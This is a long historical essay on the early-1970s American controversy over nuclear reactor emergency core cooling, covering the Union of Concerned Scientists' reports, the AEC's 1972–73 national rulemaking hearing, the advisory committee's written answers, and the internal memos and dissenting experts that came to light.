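Boston Edison began building Pilgrim in 1968 and in January 1970 applied for a licence to operate it, submitting a five-volume safety report. At the start of April 1971, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the application for power levels of up to 1,998 megawatts of heat (*Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station*, 1971). The AEC announced that month that affected people could ask for a hearing, and UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, jointly petitioned for one. Judge McGowan recounts what followed in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), the opinion that upheld the licence.

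UCS gave the licensing board 31 contentions about radiation and safety. The board rejected 17 of them as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit. UCS gave up three, and the board accepted one for a hearing. It classed the other ten as challenges to the AEC's regulations or its criteria for emergency cooling. A licensing board had to apply the AEC's rules, but it could refer challenges to the commissioners. It set these ten aside while it considered doing so.

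The interim criteria of June 1971 meant that Boston Edison needed only to show that its Pilgrim plant met them. Instead of asking whether Pilgrim's emergency cooling would work, UCS had to challenge the criteria themselves, which applied to every light-water reactor in the country.

The semiscale tests were also of limited use against Pilgrim, because they imitated pressurised-water reactors and Pilgrim was a boiling-water reactor, which makes its steam inside the reactor vessel. UCS had a better case against the AEC's general method of judging emergency cooling than against anything specific to Pilgrim.

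### The July report

UCS published its first report in late July. Walker writes that the report relied mainly on the failed semiscale tests and received wide publicity, including coverage on network television news.

The tests did not establish the main finding, that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" in a loss-of-coolant accident. In the tests, a model lost most of its emergency water, which the calculations had not predicted. That was a good reason to distrust the calculations and take the possibility of failure seriously. But concluding that failure was likely required assuming that a full-sized plant would behave like the model, which the contractor's own reports had warned against. The AEC could not soundly estimate the chance of failure either, so nobody knew how likely it was.

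The word "likely" also applied only after a major pipe had broken. Someone watching the evening news could easily have missed that condition and thought the nearest reactor was likely to melt.

UCS went on to warn of "a peace-time catastrophe" that "might well exceed anything the nation has ever known". For that to happen, a pipe has to break, the emergency cooling has to fail, the core has to melt, the containment has to give way, and the wind has to carry the radioactivity over a lot of people. Semiscale provided some evidence about the emergency cooling and none about the other steps. UCS had decent support on containment from the AEC's own 1967 task force, which had admitted that a molten core might get through the building. The 1957 estimate that the American Nuclear Society describes had put deaths at 3,400, fewer than the 6,000 or more killed by the hurricane that struck Galveston,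 Texas, in 1900. UCS was thus going beyond the published figures, although the reactors of 1971 were much larger than those of 1957 and held more radioactive material.

UCS also accused the AEC of a "manifest failure" to establish that nuclear plants were safe before starting to build them on a large scale. This accusation was better supported because it didn't depend on extrapolating from a model. The AEC had approved dozens of plants while LOFT was unfinished, and Idaho National Laboratory acknowledges in a history that nobody, there or elsewhere, had tested a loss-of-coolant accident in a large reactor. But the word "establish" is ambiguous. The law required reasonable assurance, which leaves room for engineering judgement. If UCS meant a full-scale demonstration, no reactor could have met that standard.

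In the report, UCS also demanded that the AEC issue no new operating licences until it had resolved the cooling question. Four units were being considered for licences at the time. If resolving the question meant waiting for LOFT, the moratorium would have lasted until late 1974 at the earliest. The AEC could have reduced the risk sooner by running the plants at lower power, but no experiment could determine whether that was good enough, because the answer depended on how much risk people would accept in return for electricity during a shortage.

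For plants already running, UCS asked only that "a qualified, independent group" assess the hazard. This was an oddly mild request if the plants' emergency cooling was likely to fail, because the reactors already held radioactive fuel and some had the most rudimentary cooling systems. The case for an outside review rested more on the AEC's conduct than on any test. The agency had kept the semiscale results from Congress until late April, and most members of its 1967 task force came from industry and AEC-funded laboratories. It is unclear whether there were enough independent experts for such a review, since most people who understood emergency cooling worked for the AEC, its contractors or the manufacturers. The graduate student's experience may explain why so few of them spoke up from outside.

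### The October critique

Three months later UCS published a critique of the interim criteria. It was the more technical of the two reports and, on the whole, the better argued.

UCS objected that a maximum temperature of 2,300°F (1,260°C) was too high. The Oak Ridge tests partly supported this, because cladding had turned brittle below that temperature when it stayed hot long enough. The limit therefore did not guarantee safety by itself, a worry that Oak Ridge researchers shared privately. This result does not show that a core would shatter after a few seconds at 2,300°F, or what lower limit would have been right.

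UCS also called the computer programs "highly inadequate". The semiscale tests were directly relevant to this criticism, because engineers had run them to check such programs, and some members of the AEC's own task force had similar doubts. But a poor program can overestimate or underestimate temperatures, and the AEC used pessimistic assumptions to make overestimates more likely. UCS would have needed a better calculation to show that a particular plant would overheat, and nobody had one. The objection also weakens the July report, because programs too crude to show that emergency cooling would work would also be too crude to show that it would probably fail.

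UCS's last objection was about the shape of the core. The AEC required the core to cool down while water could still flow through it, and UCS called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless" because they assumed that the core would more or less keep its shape. A program that represents the fuel as straight tubes with clear gaps between them will find that water can reach every tube. In a real accident, some of the tubes swell and narrow the gaps, less water gets through, and the tubes beside the blockage grow hotter and may swell further. A calculation that assumes the tubes are undamaged can't show whether they would stay that way. The AEC also set no numerical limit on swelling, so a reviewer had nothing to check a design against.

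This was probably the best technical point in either report. Oak Ridge's finding that cladding could swell much more than industry tests had indicated strengthened it, and the Oak Ridge staff were asking much the same question. "Meaningless" was still too harsh a word for the criteria as a whole, because they were about to force several owners to derate their reactors.

### Were the reports alarmist?

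Walker thinks the language was alarmist, and he finds no new information on emergency cooling in the July report. He also thinks the public debate overlooked much of the AEC's case, and that the problem was always solvable with enough time, money and effort.

Kendall remembered it differently, telling Aaserud that UCS had a good deal of new information and was the only group that had it, understood it and explained it to the public. Both men may be partly right, since UCS had run no experiments but was telling most of its audience something they had never heard. But Kendall's version does not fit July 1971 very well, because the *Washington Post* had put the semiscale tests on its front page two months earlier. It is a better description of the internal documents that UCS obtained later.

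Kendall also told Aaserud that critics must never overstate what is technically known, because opponents will search their work for errors. A serious error can ruin critics, he said, while a government can survive its mistakes. This is a good rule, but the phrase "likely to fail" overstated what was known.

There is still a strong case for UCS. The AEC had known about the tests since the winter, had said as little as it could, and was asking people to trust its judgement. Walker grants that UCS explained the problem in a way that ordinary people, or at least journalists, could follow, which the AEC had not done. UCS also put the burden of proof in the right place, because the AEC had to find that a plant was safe enough before licensing it. If the evidence was too weak to show that emergency cooling was inadequate, it was also weak support for running a reactor near a city. A few volunteers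 could not be expected to build a test reactor to prove that a plant was unsafe.

That argument justifies saying "you have not shown that this works", but not "this will probably fail". If UCS had made only the first claim, its position would have been nearly impossible to rebut, but it might not have received television coverage.

The physicist Bernard Cohen, a defender of nuclear power, calls the semiscale experiments "very crude". In his account, alarmed Boston scientists still demanded action, and regulators responded with new operating procedures and a crash research programme. This gives UCS a little too much credit, because the AEC had asked the budget office for emergency research money in the spring of 1971, before UCS had published anything on the subject. Cohen also dates the founding of UCS to 1972, a year after it entered the dispute.

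### From separate licences to a national hearing

By the end of the year UCS members and a few allies were working on emergency cooling in four licensing cases: Pilgrim, Indian Point II, Point Beach in Wisconsin and Shoreham on Long Island. Each case had its own board, and each board could delay a plant. On 26 November 1971 the AEC announced a rulemaking hearing, to begin in January, on whether to amend or make permanent the interim criteria it had adopted in June without a hearing. A single proceeding would let critics present their objections and, the AEC presumably hoped, remove emergency cooling from the individual cases.

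The intervenors' lawyers heard about it on the morning of 29 November and met with AEC officials that afternoon. Myron Cherry, a Chicago lawyer, set out their position in a letter of 9 December to Manning Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation. According to Cherry (1971), the intervenors had offered to stop challenging the criteria in separate licensing cases, to pool their requests for documents and to let a committee of lawyers handle the questioning. In exchange they wanted a hearing close to a trial, in which witnesses would testify under oath and face cross-examination, and the AEC would have to base its decision on the transcript. In an ordinary rulemaking, an agency could collect comments and then decide with much more freedom.

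They also asked for the AEC's relevant documents at least thirty days before the hearing opened, a panel with the power to summon experts, and the participation of the reactor manufacturers. Without the manufacturers, Cherry argued, the hearing would examine only the AEC's own computer program, and intervenors would have to challenge each manufacturer's program plant by plant. He threatened to sue if the AEC refused a fair hearing, but conceded that a lawsuit would be a wasted effort.

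The offer made sense for the intervenors, who had too much work for too few people. Cherry complained that they had relatively few technical experts, and that the AEC expected the same small group to prepare for a national hearing while fighting cases at four plants. Muntzing had seemed sympathetic to pausing the local arguments over cooling, but when intervenors asked for a pause at Point Beach, his staff did not support them.

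The announcement hurt UCS at Pilgrim. The board ruled that UCS could now take its objections to the national hearing, so it dropped them from the local case and heard only the one contention it had accepted, from 6 to 8 December. Boston Edison received its operating licence in September 1972, more than a year before the AEC adopted a final rule on emergency cooling.

In December, by contrast, the Indian Point II board announced that it did not have enough information to grant a licence, because of the uncertainties about emergency cooling and the interim criteria. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had rushed out the criteria in June largely to prevent a board from reaching that conclusion. Samuel Jensch, a lawyer, chaired the board, and its other members were John Geyer and R. B. Briggs. They already had a long hearing record, as the transcript of their 17 November session, the AEC's *In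 the Matter of Consolidated Edison Company of New York* (1971), begins at page 3,920.

The AEC had already called the national hearing when the board made its announcement, but the announcement encouraged intervenors elsewhere to challenge the criteria. Jensch had also sent questions about the criteria up for a ruling. An AEC appeal board decided two of them on 10 March 1972, according to a filing in the case, *Motion for Reconsideration and Alternatively to Certify Questions Involved to the Commission* (1972). By then, the national hearing had been running since January.

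## The national hearing on emergency cooling, 1972–73

The hearing on the interim criteria opened on 27 January 1972. Ford and Kendall write that no earlier public hearing had let outsiders examine the AEC's safety policy or how the agency had made it. The main phase ended on 11 December after 122 days of sessions. On more than 50 of those days, the Consolidated National Intervenors (CNI), a coalition whose technical arm was UCS, could question other participants' witnesses, including the regulator's experts.

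### A rulemaking with parts of a trial

The AEC's licensing cases, unlike ordinary rulemakings, resembled trials. According to a paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999), the AEC had thought that sworn testimony and cross-examination would resolve complicated safety issues more completely and build public confidence in its decisions. For emergency cooling, the AEC combined the two procedures "on an experimental basis", as the commissioners put it in June 1972.

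The law probably did not require the AEC to go so far. The Environmental Law Reporter's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* summarises a dispute from the same period over car exhaust standards, in which a federal court held that a technical proceeding could be fair without a general right of cross-examination.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) describes how the hearing worked. It is one party's account, and rather self-satisfied in tone, but it cites the rules and orders it relies on. The participants filed written testimony and then questioned one another's witnesses. In October 1972 the regulatory staff filed a second round of testimony that revised its position, and more questioning followed. The participants then exchanged closing statements and commented on them.

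The board ran the sessions and ruled on which questions witnesses had to answer. The commissioners reserved the decision for themselves and promised to base it only on the hearing record. The staff therefore ignored new information that three manufacturers offered with or after their closing statements, saying it was outside the record and too incomplete to evaluate.

The hearing had no formal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's files. Participants had to make "appropriate" documents available and produce, on request, any document they relied on. Unfavourable reports that nobody had cited were therefore harder to get than cited ones. The commissioners partly remedied this on 4 February, eight days into the hearing, by ordering the release of internal AEC memoranda that they could have withheld.

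The board also had no power to subpoena witnesses, so CNI depended on the other participants to present people worth questioning. Besides thirteen witnesses for its own position, the staff brought five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor for the Idaho tests. Several of the Oak Ridge and Aerojet witnesses disagreed with the staff on technical points.

The AEC had given the intervenors part of what Cherry requested in his letter of December 1971:

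| What the intervenors wanted | What the AEC did |
|---|---|
| A decision based on the transcript | Agreed to decide on the record |
| Full cross-examination, as in a trial | Allowed "relevant questioning" of other participants' witnesses |
| The manufacturers as parties | Admitted all four |
| All documents at least 30 days before the hearing | Required participants to produce what they relied on; ordered the release of internal memoranda after the hearing had begun |
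| Power to subpoena experts | Refused |
| A law professor or judge as chairman, or a larger board including Samuel Jensch | Kept its own chairman and a board of three |

Nathaniel Goodrich, a lawyer from the AEC's licensing board panel, chaired the board. The second member, John Buck, sat on the AEC's appeal board. Ford and Kendall describe the whole board as "composed of AEC employees", which is doubtful for the third member, Lawrence Quarles, who was dean of engineering at the University of Virginia. Still, the AEC chose all three, and Cherry had proposed replacing Goodrich to avoid any question of bias. The board's independence mattered less because it was not making the final decision, but it controlled the questions, and CNI's case depended on the answers.

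### Who took part, and with what

Federal judge John Pratt counted eleven full participants in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, his July 1973 ruling in a related lawsuit: the regulatory staff; four reactor manufacturers (General Electric, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox); a consortium of electric utilities; CNI; a Long Island environmental group; and the states of Minnesota, Vermont and Maine. The staff wrote of seven "primary" participants, presumably leaving out the states and the Long Island group. The staff counted seventeen utilities, while Ford and Kendall say there were eighteen.

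When CNI applied in December 1971 to take part, it listed more than fifty organisations and individuals. The board let it add at least one more the following June, which helps explain why later accounts put the total at about sixty. The coalition was much weaker than that number suggests, because hardly anyone besides Kendall and Ford did its technical work. Lawyers were easier to find, and Cherry had written on behalf of himself and eight others.

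On the other side, each manufacturer had engineers who knew its reactors and the computer programs used to assess them. The staff had its own reviewers and could consult the Idaho and Oak Ridge laboratories. Utilities could pass their legal and technical costs on to customers, while CNI had to find donors.

CNI could not expect public money either. *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976) describes a case in which a federal appeals court refused to make a utility or a government commission pay intervenors' costs without much clearer authority from Congress. The AEC did not reach a tentative view on its own power to help intervenors until November 1974, almost a year after adopting the final cooling rule.

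The amount of paperwork favoured the larger organisations. The transcript of the main phase filled 122 volumes and more than 22,000 pages, which Ford and Kendall round down to 20,000. Reading it at two minutes a page would take one person about eighteen working weeks. There were also more than 260 exhibits, and the staff estimated that participants received well over 50,000 pages of documents. Some histories say the hearing lasted 135 days, probably because they include sessions on environmental effects, a phase that was still open in July 1973.

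### Questioning as a way to get evidence

CNI had no test rig or computer program of its own to set against the manufacturers', but it could question the people who had run the tests and written the programs about how much they knew. If a witness admitted that a number was a guess, the admission went into the record on which the commissioners had promised to base their decision.

CNI took about two-fifths of the questioning days, a large share for a single participant. The staff complained that much of the transcript consisted of CNI's "hostile questioning of adverse witnesses", along with "seemingly interminable arguments" among the lawyers and between the lawyers and the board. The commissioners thought the atmosphere was too much like a criminal trial in the popular media.

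On 23 February, less than a month after the hearing opened, the commissioners intervened without being asked. They complained that the hearing was moving slowly and that the questioning had paid too little attention to substance, and they told the participants to concentrate on the technical merits of the criteria. Some impatience was reasonable, but this kind of questioning is bound to be slow. A calculation may rest on dozens of assumptions, and a questioner has to go through them one at a time to find out which have experimental support.

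The board became stricter as the hearing went on. During the second round of testimony, one participant asked to question fifteen more witnesses. The staff was willing to produce all but two, who had no part in that testimony. The board insisted on limiting questions to the technical areas on which the witnesses had expressed views, and the participant dropped the request.

Questioning also produces short answers that are easy to quote without their qualifications. Kendall later used excerpts from the hearing in affidavits for the lawsuit that Pratt decided, to support a claim that the AEC's cooling experts were "virtually unanimous" in thinking the interim criteria insufficient. The AEC's side replied with affidavits indicating that some of the excerpts misrepresented the experts' views. Pratt did not decide which side had represented those views correctly, but the dispute is a reason to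 read the answers in full.

### The advisory committee answers in writing

The witnesses CNI most wanted included the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, who had been recording their doubts about emergency cooling since the 1960s, but they declined to appear. Their chairman, C. P. Siess (1972), in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, told the new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, that the committee's advice should reach the public only in written consensus reports and that neither members nor their staff should take part in person. The commissioners agreed the day before the hearing opened, but allowed participants to send the committee a reasonable number of written questions.

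This arrangement had some merit, because fifteen part-time advisers might speak less frankly to one another if a lawyer could later ask each of them who had disagreed. But it also hid any disagreement, which was what CNI wanted to find.

CNI submitted 86 questions on 15 September 1972. A week later the board allowed fifteen outright and three with conditions, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered seventeen under oath at the end of October. CNI had drafted the questions as a lawyer would. Most required the committee to answer yes or no first and then explain "in specific detail".

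One set of questions concerned the FLECHT experiments, in which engineers measured how well emergency water carried heat away from electrically heated rods. CNI asked whether the tests on pressurised-water reactor cooling could be cited as demonstrating that the emergency system worked. The committee said no, explaining that these were heat-transfer tests that supplied information for calculations and covered only the reflood phase. It gave much the same answer about a test of the sprays in boiling-water reactors. Neither answer implied that the systems would fail, but with LOFT still unfinished, CNI could now cite the AEC's own advisers against anyone who offered FLECHT as proof.

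CNI got further with a series of questions about the safety margin. It asked whether the approved evaluation models always overestimated the highest cladding temperature, and the committee said they did not, because the result depended on values the analyst had to choose. CNI then asked whether anyone had meaningfully quantified how conservative the models were, and the committee said no. Finally, CNI asked whether, if important uncertainties remained, anyone could establish that a calculation was conservative overall without quantifying them. The committee again said no, because no one can formally compute the uncertainty of a result without knowing the uncertainties of its inputs.

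The committee had confirmed that nobody knew how large the margin was, but it also said that the models, used with suitable values, were cautious enough for an interim period. Both can be true, because experienced engineers can judge that a margin is ample without being able to calculate it. Readers would find the committee's answers acceptable if they thought "reasonable assurance" left room for such judgement, but alarming if they wanted a demonstration.

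CNI also asked about the assumption, in calculations for pressurised-water reactors, that coolant flow through the hottest channel of the core during blowdown was 0.8 times the average. The committee agreed that the figure was arbitrary and said the true value might be higher or lower. If it were 0.6, the hottest fuel would get a quarter less coolant than the calculation assumed. The point was modest beside UCS's warnings of catastrophe, but the regulators could act on it, and the staff later proposed replacing the factor with a more realistic calculation.

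The committee did not concede everything. CNI suggested calling an analysis "conservative" if it predicted hotter cladding, or a longer time at high temperature, than would really occur. The committee rejected this definition because other aspects of an accident also affect safety. It considered the FLECHT data adequate for interim use, although extrapolating from them added uncertainty. It accepted that the interim criteria probably gave some plants more margin than others, but saw no need for the margins to be equal.

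When CNI asked which parts of the models were not yet proven conservative, the committee gave thirteen examples, including the treatment of decay heat, the flow out of the broken pipe, the brittleness of the cladding and the distribution of emergency water. The committee used "proven" strictly, to mean fully confirmed by experiments and supporting analysis. It added that if the criteria were used appropriately, there was still reasonable assurance that current reactors could run "without undue risk" to the public. The staff pointed out that the committee had used identical language in its letter of 7 January. The committee may have repeated it after nine months of testimony because it saw no reason to change its mind, or because it was easier to reuse wording that all its members had already agreed on.

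Another answer, about boiling-water reactors, should have worried the regulators more than it apparently did. General Electric had the only manufacturer's model for these reactors, and until recently the staff had been unable to analyse their emergency cooling independently. The committee wanted an approved independent model. Pilgrim, a boiling-water reactor, had received its operating licence the month before.

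One member, David Okrent, added his own remarks. Recent boiling-water plants had two ways of cooling the core, spraying it and flooding it, and either was supposed to be sufficient alone. Okrent said there should therefore be an approved model for the flooding system by itself. His comment suggests what CNI might have learned by questioning members separately. A lawyer questioning them in person could also have asked which of the thirteen unproven items mattered most, or what would happen if several were wrong at once. CNI argued that the AEC had made a procedural error in how it arranged to get the committee's views. The staff replied that the commissioners had been free to choose written questions, and suggested that CNI was unhappy with the answer about reasonable assurance.

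### What the hearing left out

CNI objected most strongly to the limits on what it could discuss. Its complaint covered eight subjects:

- the causes of loss-of-coolant accidents;
- the probability of such accidents;
- their consequences;
- "defence in depth", the AEC's practice of relying on several layers of protection;
- failures of steam generator tubes;
- failures of pressure vessels;
- fuel densification, a change in the uranium fuel that engineers had discovered in operating reactors;
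- the emergency cooling designs of individual manufacturers.

CNI called the board's rulings on scope "prejudicial misconduct". The staff answered that a rule on emergency cooling has to assume that a pipe has broken and then set the performance the cooling system must achieve. Neither the cause of the break nor its likelihood changes whether the water will cool the core. The staff also said that the consequences of a meltdown were irrelevant, since the criteria were meant to prevent one. It called the complaint about defence in depth exaggerated, because the commissioners had allowed some discussion of it as background. Other AEC regulations covered pressure vessels and steam generator tubes, and licensing boards could examine individual designs.

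The assumption that a pipe had broken helped CNI in one respect. Since 1971 the AEC had answered critics by saying that a loss-of-coolant accident was extremely unlikely, but in the hearing that argument could not justify a weak cooling system.

The staff's argument is less convincing on the question of how strict the criteria should be. In a simplified form, the risk from this kind of accident is:

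risk = P(break) × P(cooling fails, given a break) × harm

The hearing was about the middle term, the chance that emergency cooling would fail after a pipe broke. Engineers can study that term on its own, but they need the others to say how small it has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that emergency cooling would fail once in every ten breaks and each failure would lead to a meltdown. If a large pipe broke once in a million years of reactor operation, there would be one meltdown every ten million reactor-years. If it broke once in a thousand years, there would be one every ten thousand, and a country with a hundred reactors could expect one in a century. The same cooling system might be acceptable at the lower break rate but not at the higher one.

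The staff also argued that limiting the hearing's scope could not prejudice anyone, because the rule would not cover any subject the hearing excluded. Critics could still raise those subjects in licensing cases or petition for another rulemaking. This was a reasonable answer for questions about a particular plant's design, but it was less helpful for general questions such as how often large pipes break, because critics would have to argue them plant by plant or persuade the AEC to hold a second national hearing.

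The staff itself brought probability into its case by calling a loss-of-coolant accident "highly unlikely" in its draft introduction to the new rule. CNI had not been free to explore that claim in the main phase of the hearing. The staff dealt with the likelihood of accidents in its environmental statement instead, and the commissioners offered further hearings on the parts of that statement that covered new topics.

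The exclusion of fuel densification was the hardest to justify. The staff had included a chapter on it for information in its October testimony, but the chapter was struck out as beyond the scope of the hearing. That same week, the advisory committee recommended that the evaluation models account for densification. The staff preferred to handle it plant by plant because fuels differed. Yet it wrote in its proposed introduction that every cooling evaluation must take densification into account where appropriate.

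The dispute over emergency cooling soon reached the courts. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Friends of the Earth v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1973) reports that Chief Judge Bazelon let nine plants keep running at their authorised power while the AEC studied the problem. For less urgent cases, he suggested that the agency hear experts with opposing views and allow some cross-examination, much as it had just done for emergency cooling.

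### An outside judgement

Steven Ebbin, a political scientist, and Raphael Kasper, a physicist, were much more critical of such hearings. With National Science Foundation funding, they studied the cooling hearing and two licensing cases, interviewing more than a hundred people and spending 48 days at hearings. In *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, a 1975 review of their book of the same name, the nuclear engineer Dick Duffey reports that they found the hearing process a failure and heavily weighted against citizens. Duffey had been the advisory committee's technical secretary and disliked some of Ebbin and Kasper's proposals, but still thought the book well worth the industry's attention.

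Ebbin and Kasper thought long, bitter hearings were a poor way to resolve technical issues and had become an opportunity for public complaint. The environmental group Friends of the Earth was also unimpressed, and compared some of the dialogue to "missing pages of Lewis Carroll".

Calling the cooling hearing a failure seems too strong, because the questioning established what the AEC's advisers would say under oath about the size of the safety margin, which press releases and private letters had not. Legal arguments over relevance were unlikely to reveal how steam behaves in a reactor vessel, however, and questioning could not replace the missing experiments. Ebbin and Kasper themselves recommended more hearings on problems common to many plants. They also wanted licence applicants to pay for intervenors, the government to fund independent assessment centres, and bodies outside the agencies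 to judge the disputes.

The trial-like format lasted for decades in reactor licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced it with less formal hearings in 2004, and a federal appeals court let the change stand, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group that had sued to stop it.

Ebbin and Kasper also found that scientists who intervened in these cases had too little data. At the cooling hearing, CNI got much of the data it was missing from the AEC's own files.

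## Internal documents and dissenting government experts

Some AEC papers on emergency cooling leaked. The regulatory staff handed over others for the hearing, and the commissioners released memoranda that they could lawfully have withheld. Critics later got more through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue an agency that refuses. The date of a paper's release mattered as much as its contents, because the commissioners had promised to base their decision on the hearing record, and CNI could no longer question witnesses about new material once the main phase ended on 11 December 1972.

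| Papers or information | How they came out | Before the main phase ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Semiscale test results | A talk at a scientific meeting, then Congress and the press | Yes |
| William Cottrell's letter from Oak Ridge, 1971 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Internal AEC memoranda on emergency cooling | Commissioners' order of 4 February 1972 | Yes |
| Drafts, consultants' comments and notes behind the staff's October 1972 testimony | Regulatory staff supplied them | Yes |
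| Views of two dissenting staff members | Regulatory staff put them on the record | Yes |
| About 200 papers on a 1960s accident study | Freedom of Information suits and threats of suits | No, 1973 |
| Joseph Hendrie's memo on containment, 1972 | Freedom of Information suit and pressure from Congress | No, 1977 or later |
| Stephen Hanauer's file of plant mishaps | Freedom of Information Act | No, shortly before October 1979 |

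### Leaks and a letter from Oak Ridge

The leaks are the hardest to trace, because people who pass on information unofficially try not to leave a record. In the best-documented leak, a researcher's remarks about the semiscale tests reached two members of Congress and then the *Washington Post* in the spring of 1971. Nobody in that chain is known to have given papers to UCS. Walker judged that the group's July 1971 report contained nothing new about emergency cooling, so at that stage UCS either had no unpublished technical papers or did not use them.

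William Cottrell directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had run the cladding tests. After the AEC announced the interim criteria, he wrote to the agency that his staff doubted the criteria were sound. The staff worried that a 2,300°F (1,260°C) limit would not prevent brittleness under all conditions, and they could not see how the criteria would keep the core in a shape that water could cool.

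Cottrell, a specialist, told his sponsor that the rule had two weak points. He accepted that "the wide gaps in our knowledge" ruled out definitive criteria for the time being, and he offered to help improve the interim ones. Nothing in Walker's summary suggests that Cottrell expected emergency cooling to fail or wanted plants to shut down.

UCS made the same two objections in its October 1971 critique. The overlap is weak evidence that someone at Oak Ridge had been talking to UCS, because anyone who compared the Oak Ridge cladding results with the interim criteria would probably have noticed the same problems. It is unclear when UCS first saw the letter or who supplied it.

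### What the AEC handed over

The order of 4 February 1972 was unusual because the memoranda were privileged. Courts generally let an agency withhold internal advice, on the theory that officials will stop writing frankly if they expect opponents to read it. The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for the same purpose. The commissioners gave up that protection for the hearing.

According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the staff went further and supplied "drafts of drafts", all its consultants' written comments on its testimony, and more than a hundred pages of notes that secretaries had taken while staff and consultants talked. The staff wrote that it had tried to provide "any and all documents - however remotely relevant". An agency determined to hide disagreement would not have released such papers, because a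 questioner could compare a consultant's comment with the final testimony and ask why the staff had left out a reservation.

The staff's estimate of well over 50,000 pages is less impressive than it sounds. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read that many, and the main phase of the hearing lasted about 45 weeks. CNI's few technical people also had to prepare questions and attend the sessions. Ford and Kendall estimated that the hearing record contained roughly 20,000 pages of written documents, about as many as the transcript. Both figures may be right if the staff counted everything that participants received and Ford and Kendall counted only what became part of the record. In that case, most of the pages that participants received never entered the record.

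The memoranda also arrived only after the hearing had begun, so CNI had to work out its questions while the witnesses were already testifying.

A better test of the staff's openness is whether it withheld anything important. On 20 September 1972, in the eighth month of the hearing, Stephen Hanauer sent senior colleagues "an idea to kick around". He had led the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, but this idea concerned the containment building. In *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1972) proposed that the AEC discourage one type of containment and, after a date to be decided, stop accepting it in new applications for construction permits.

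In a pressure-suppression containment, steam from a broken pipe condenses as it passes through a pool of water or a compartment of ice. This keeps the pressure lower, so the containment building can be smaller or weaker. But if some of the steam leaks past the water or ice, the pressure may be higher than the building was designed for. General Electric used water for its boiling-water reactors, and Westinghouse was proposing ice. Hanauer acknowledged that these designs had some safety advantages but wrote that "on balance I believe the disadvantages are preponderant".

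Joseph Hendrie, the AEC's deputy director for technical review, replied on 25 September. *Containment of a reactor meltdown* (Beyea and von Hippel, 1982) prints his memo in full. Hendrie found the idea attractive in some ways, because an ordinary "dry" containment dealt with escaping steam by "brute simplicity". But he wrote that everyone in the field, including the advisory committee, had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". It would cast doubt on licensed plants, make others under review impossible to license, and create "more turmoil than I can stand".

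The memo became public only after Hendrie was appointed chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1977, UCS sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and Congress added pressure. The staff had told the AEC in April 1973 that it had made available every document with the remotest relevance. That claim was too broad as worded, though it may well have been true of papers about the cooling systems themselves. The staff could fairly reply that the hearing was about emergency cooling and that containment was another subject, but containment protects the public if emergency cooling fails, and the AEC regularly cited its several layers of protection when people asked about cooling.

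Daniel Ford has used Hanauer's memos to argue that the AEC ignored its own experts. He writes in *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* (2022) that Hanauer sent his warnings to other officials, often lawyers and political appointees with no scientific training, who filed them away. But this memo went to senior regulatory officials, and Hendrie, who was in charge of technical review, answered it within five days. He understood the technical argument and rejected the proposal largely because of what it would do to the industry and to his own workload, which is arguably worse than filing the memo away.

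### The witnesses and staff who disagreed

In its closing statement, the regulatory staff wrote that some of the twelve witnesses from Oak Ridge and Idaho "at least initially" expressed "some disagreement" with its technical views. The staff did not name those witnesses in that passage or say how many had disagreed.

The word "initially" suggests that some of the witnesses later changed their minds. But between the first round of testimony and the closing statement, the staff had changed its own proposals, partly on the basis of cladding experiments like Oak Ridge's. If a witness objected in the spring but not in the autumn, the staff might have persuaded the witness, or it might have accepted the objection.

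Two members of the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff went further than "some disagreement". The staff said they had disagreed "in large measure" with its original position and put their views on the record, but did not name them in the closing statement. The staff deserves credit for this, because in most agencies an employee who loses an internal argument cannot expect the winners to share the losing case with the agency's opponents.

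The record of an advisory committee meeting held some time after May 1970 includes comments by a Dr Rosen, an expert who had serious doubts about the AEC's methods. Rosen told the committee that the computer programs could not predict what would happen if a large "cold leg" broke. The cold leg is the pipe that carries cooled water back into the reactor vessel, and the Idaho engineers had opened a hole in the same pipe in their model. Rosen said that the calculations relied on gross assumptions and that a number of people who knew the programs thought nobody could believe the results. He did not expect anyone to solve the problem within a year.

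Rosen's objection was more fundamental than Cottrell's. Cottrell's staff doubted a temperature limit and wanted a clearer rule about the shape of the core, and the AEC could deal with both by tightening the criteria. Rosen doubted the calculation a company would use to show that it met any criteria. If he was right about large breaks, lowering the temperature limit by a hundred degrees would give the public some extra margin, but the AEC still wouldn't know whether a given plant stayed under the limit.

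He may have been too pessimistic, because the staff's cautious assumptions were supposed to make up for errors in the programs. But the AEC's experts disagreed about whether those assumptions were cautious enough, and Harold Price, the head of the regulatory staff, had publicly expressed confidence in June 1971 despite this disagreement. Price could have accurately said that most of his experts were satisfied and some were not, which would have left critics with much less to expose.

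### Researchers and regulators

The laboratories worked for the same agency as the regulators, but most of the AEC's researchers were not its employees, which may help explain why their doubts surprised the regulators. In 1969 the agency employed about 7,200 people directly and about 125,000 through contractors. Union Carbide, for example, ran Oak Ridge. The safety researchers also depended on Milton Shaw's reactor development division for money, while the people who most needed their results were on the regulatory staff.

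Walker describes years of friction between the two offices, despite informal contacts and a joint steering committee that the AEC set up in 1965. The regulators complained that Shaw's division did not always tell them what research projects would cost or when they would finish. Peter Morris, who ran reactor licensing, wrote of "an urgent requirement" for this information so that money could go to the most useful work. The regulators and the advisory committee also asked for a study of reactor designs that could survive a melted core, but Shaw and his staff ignored the request.

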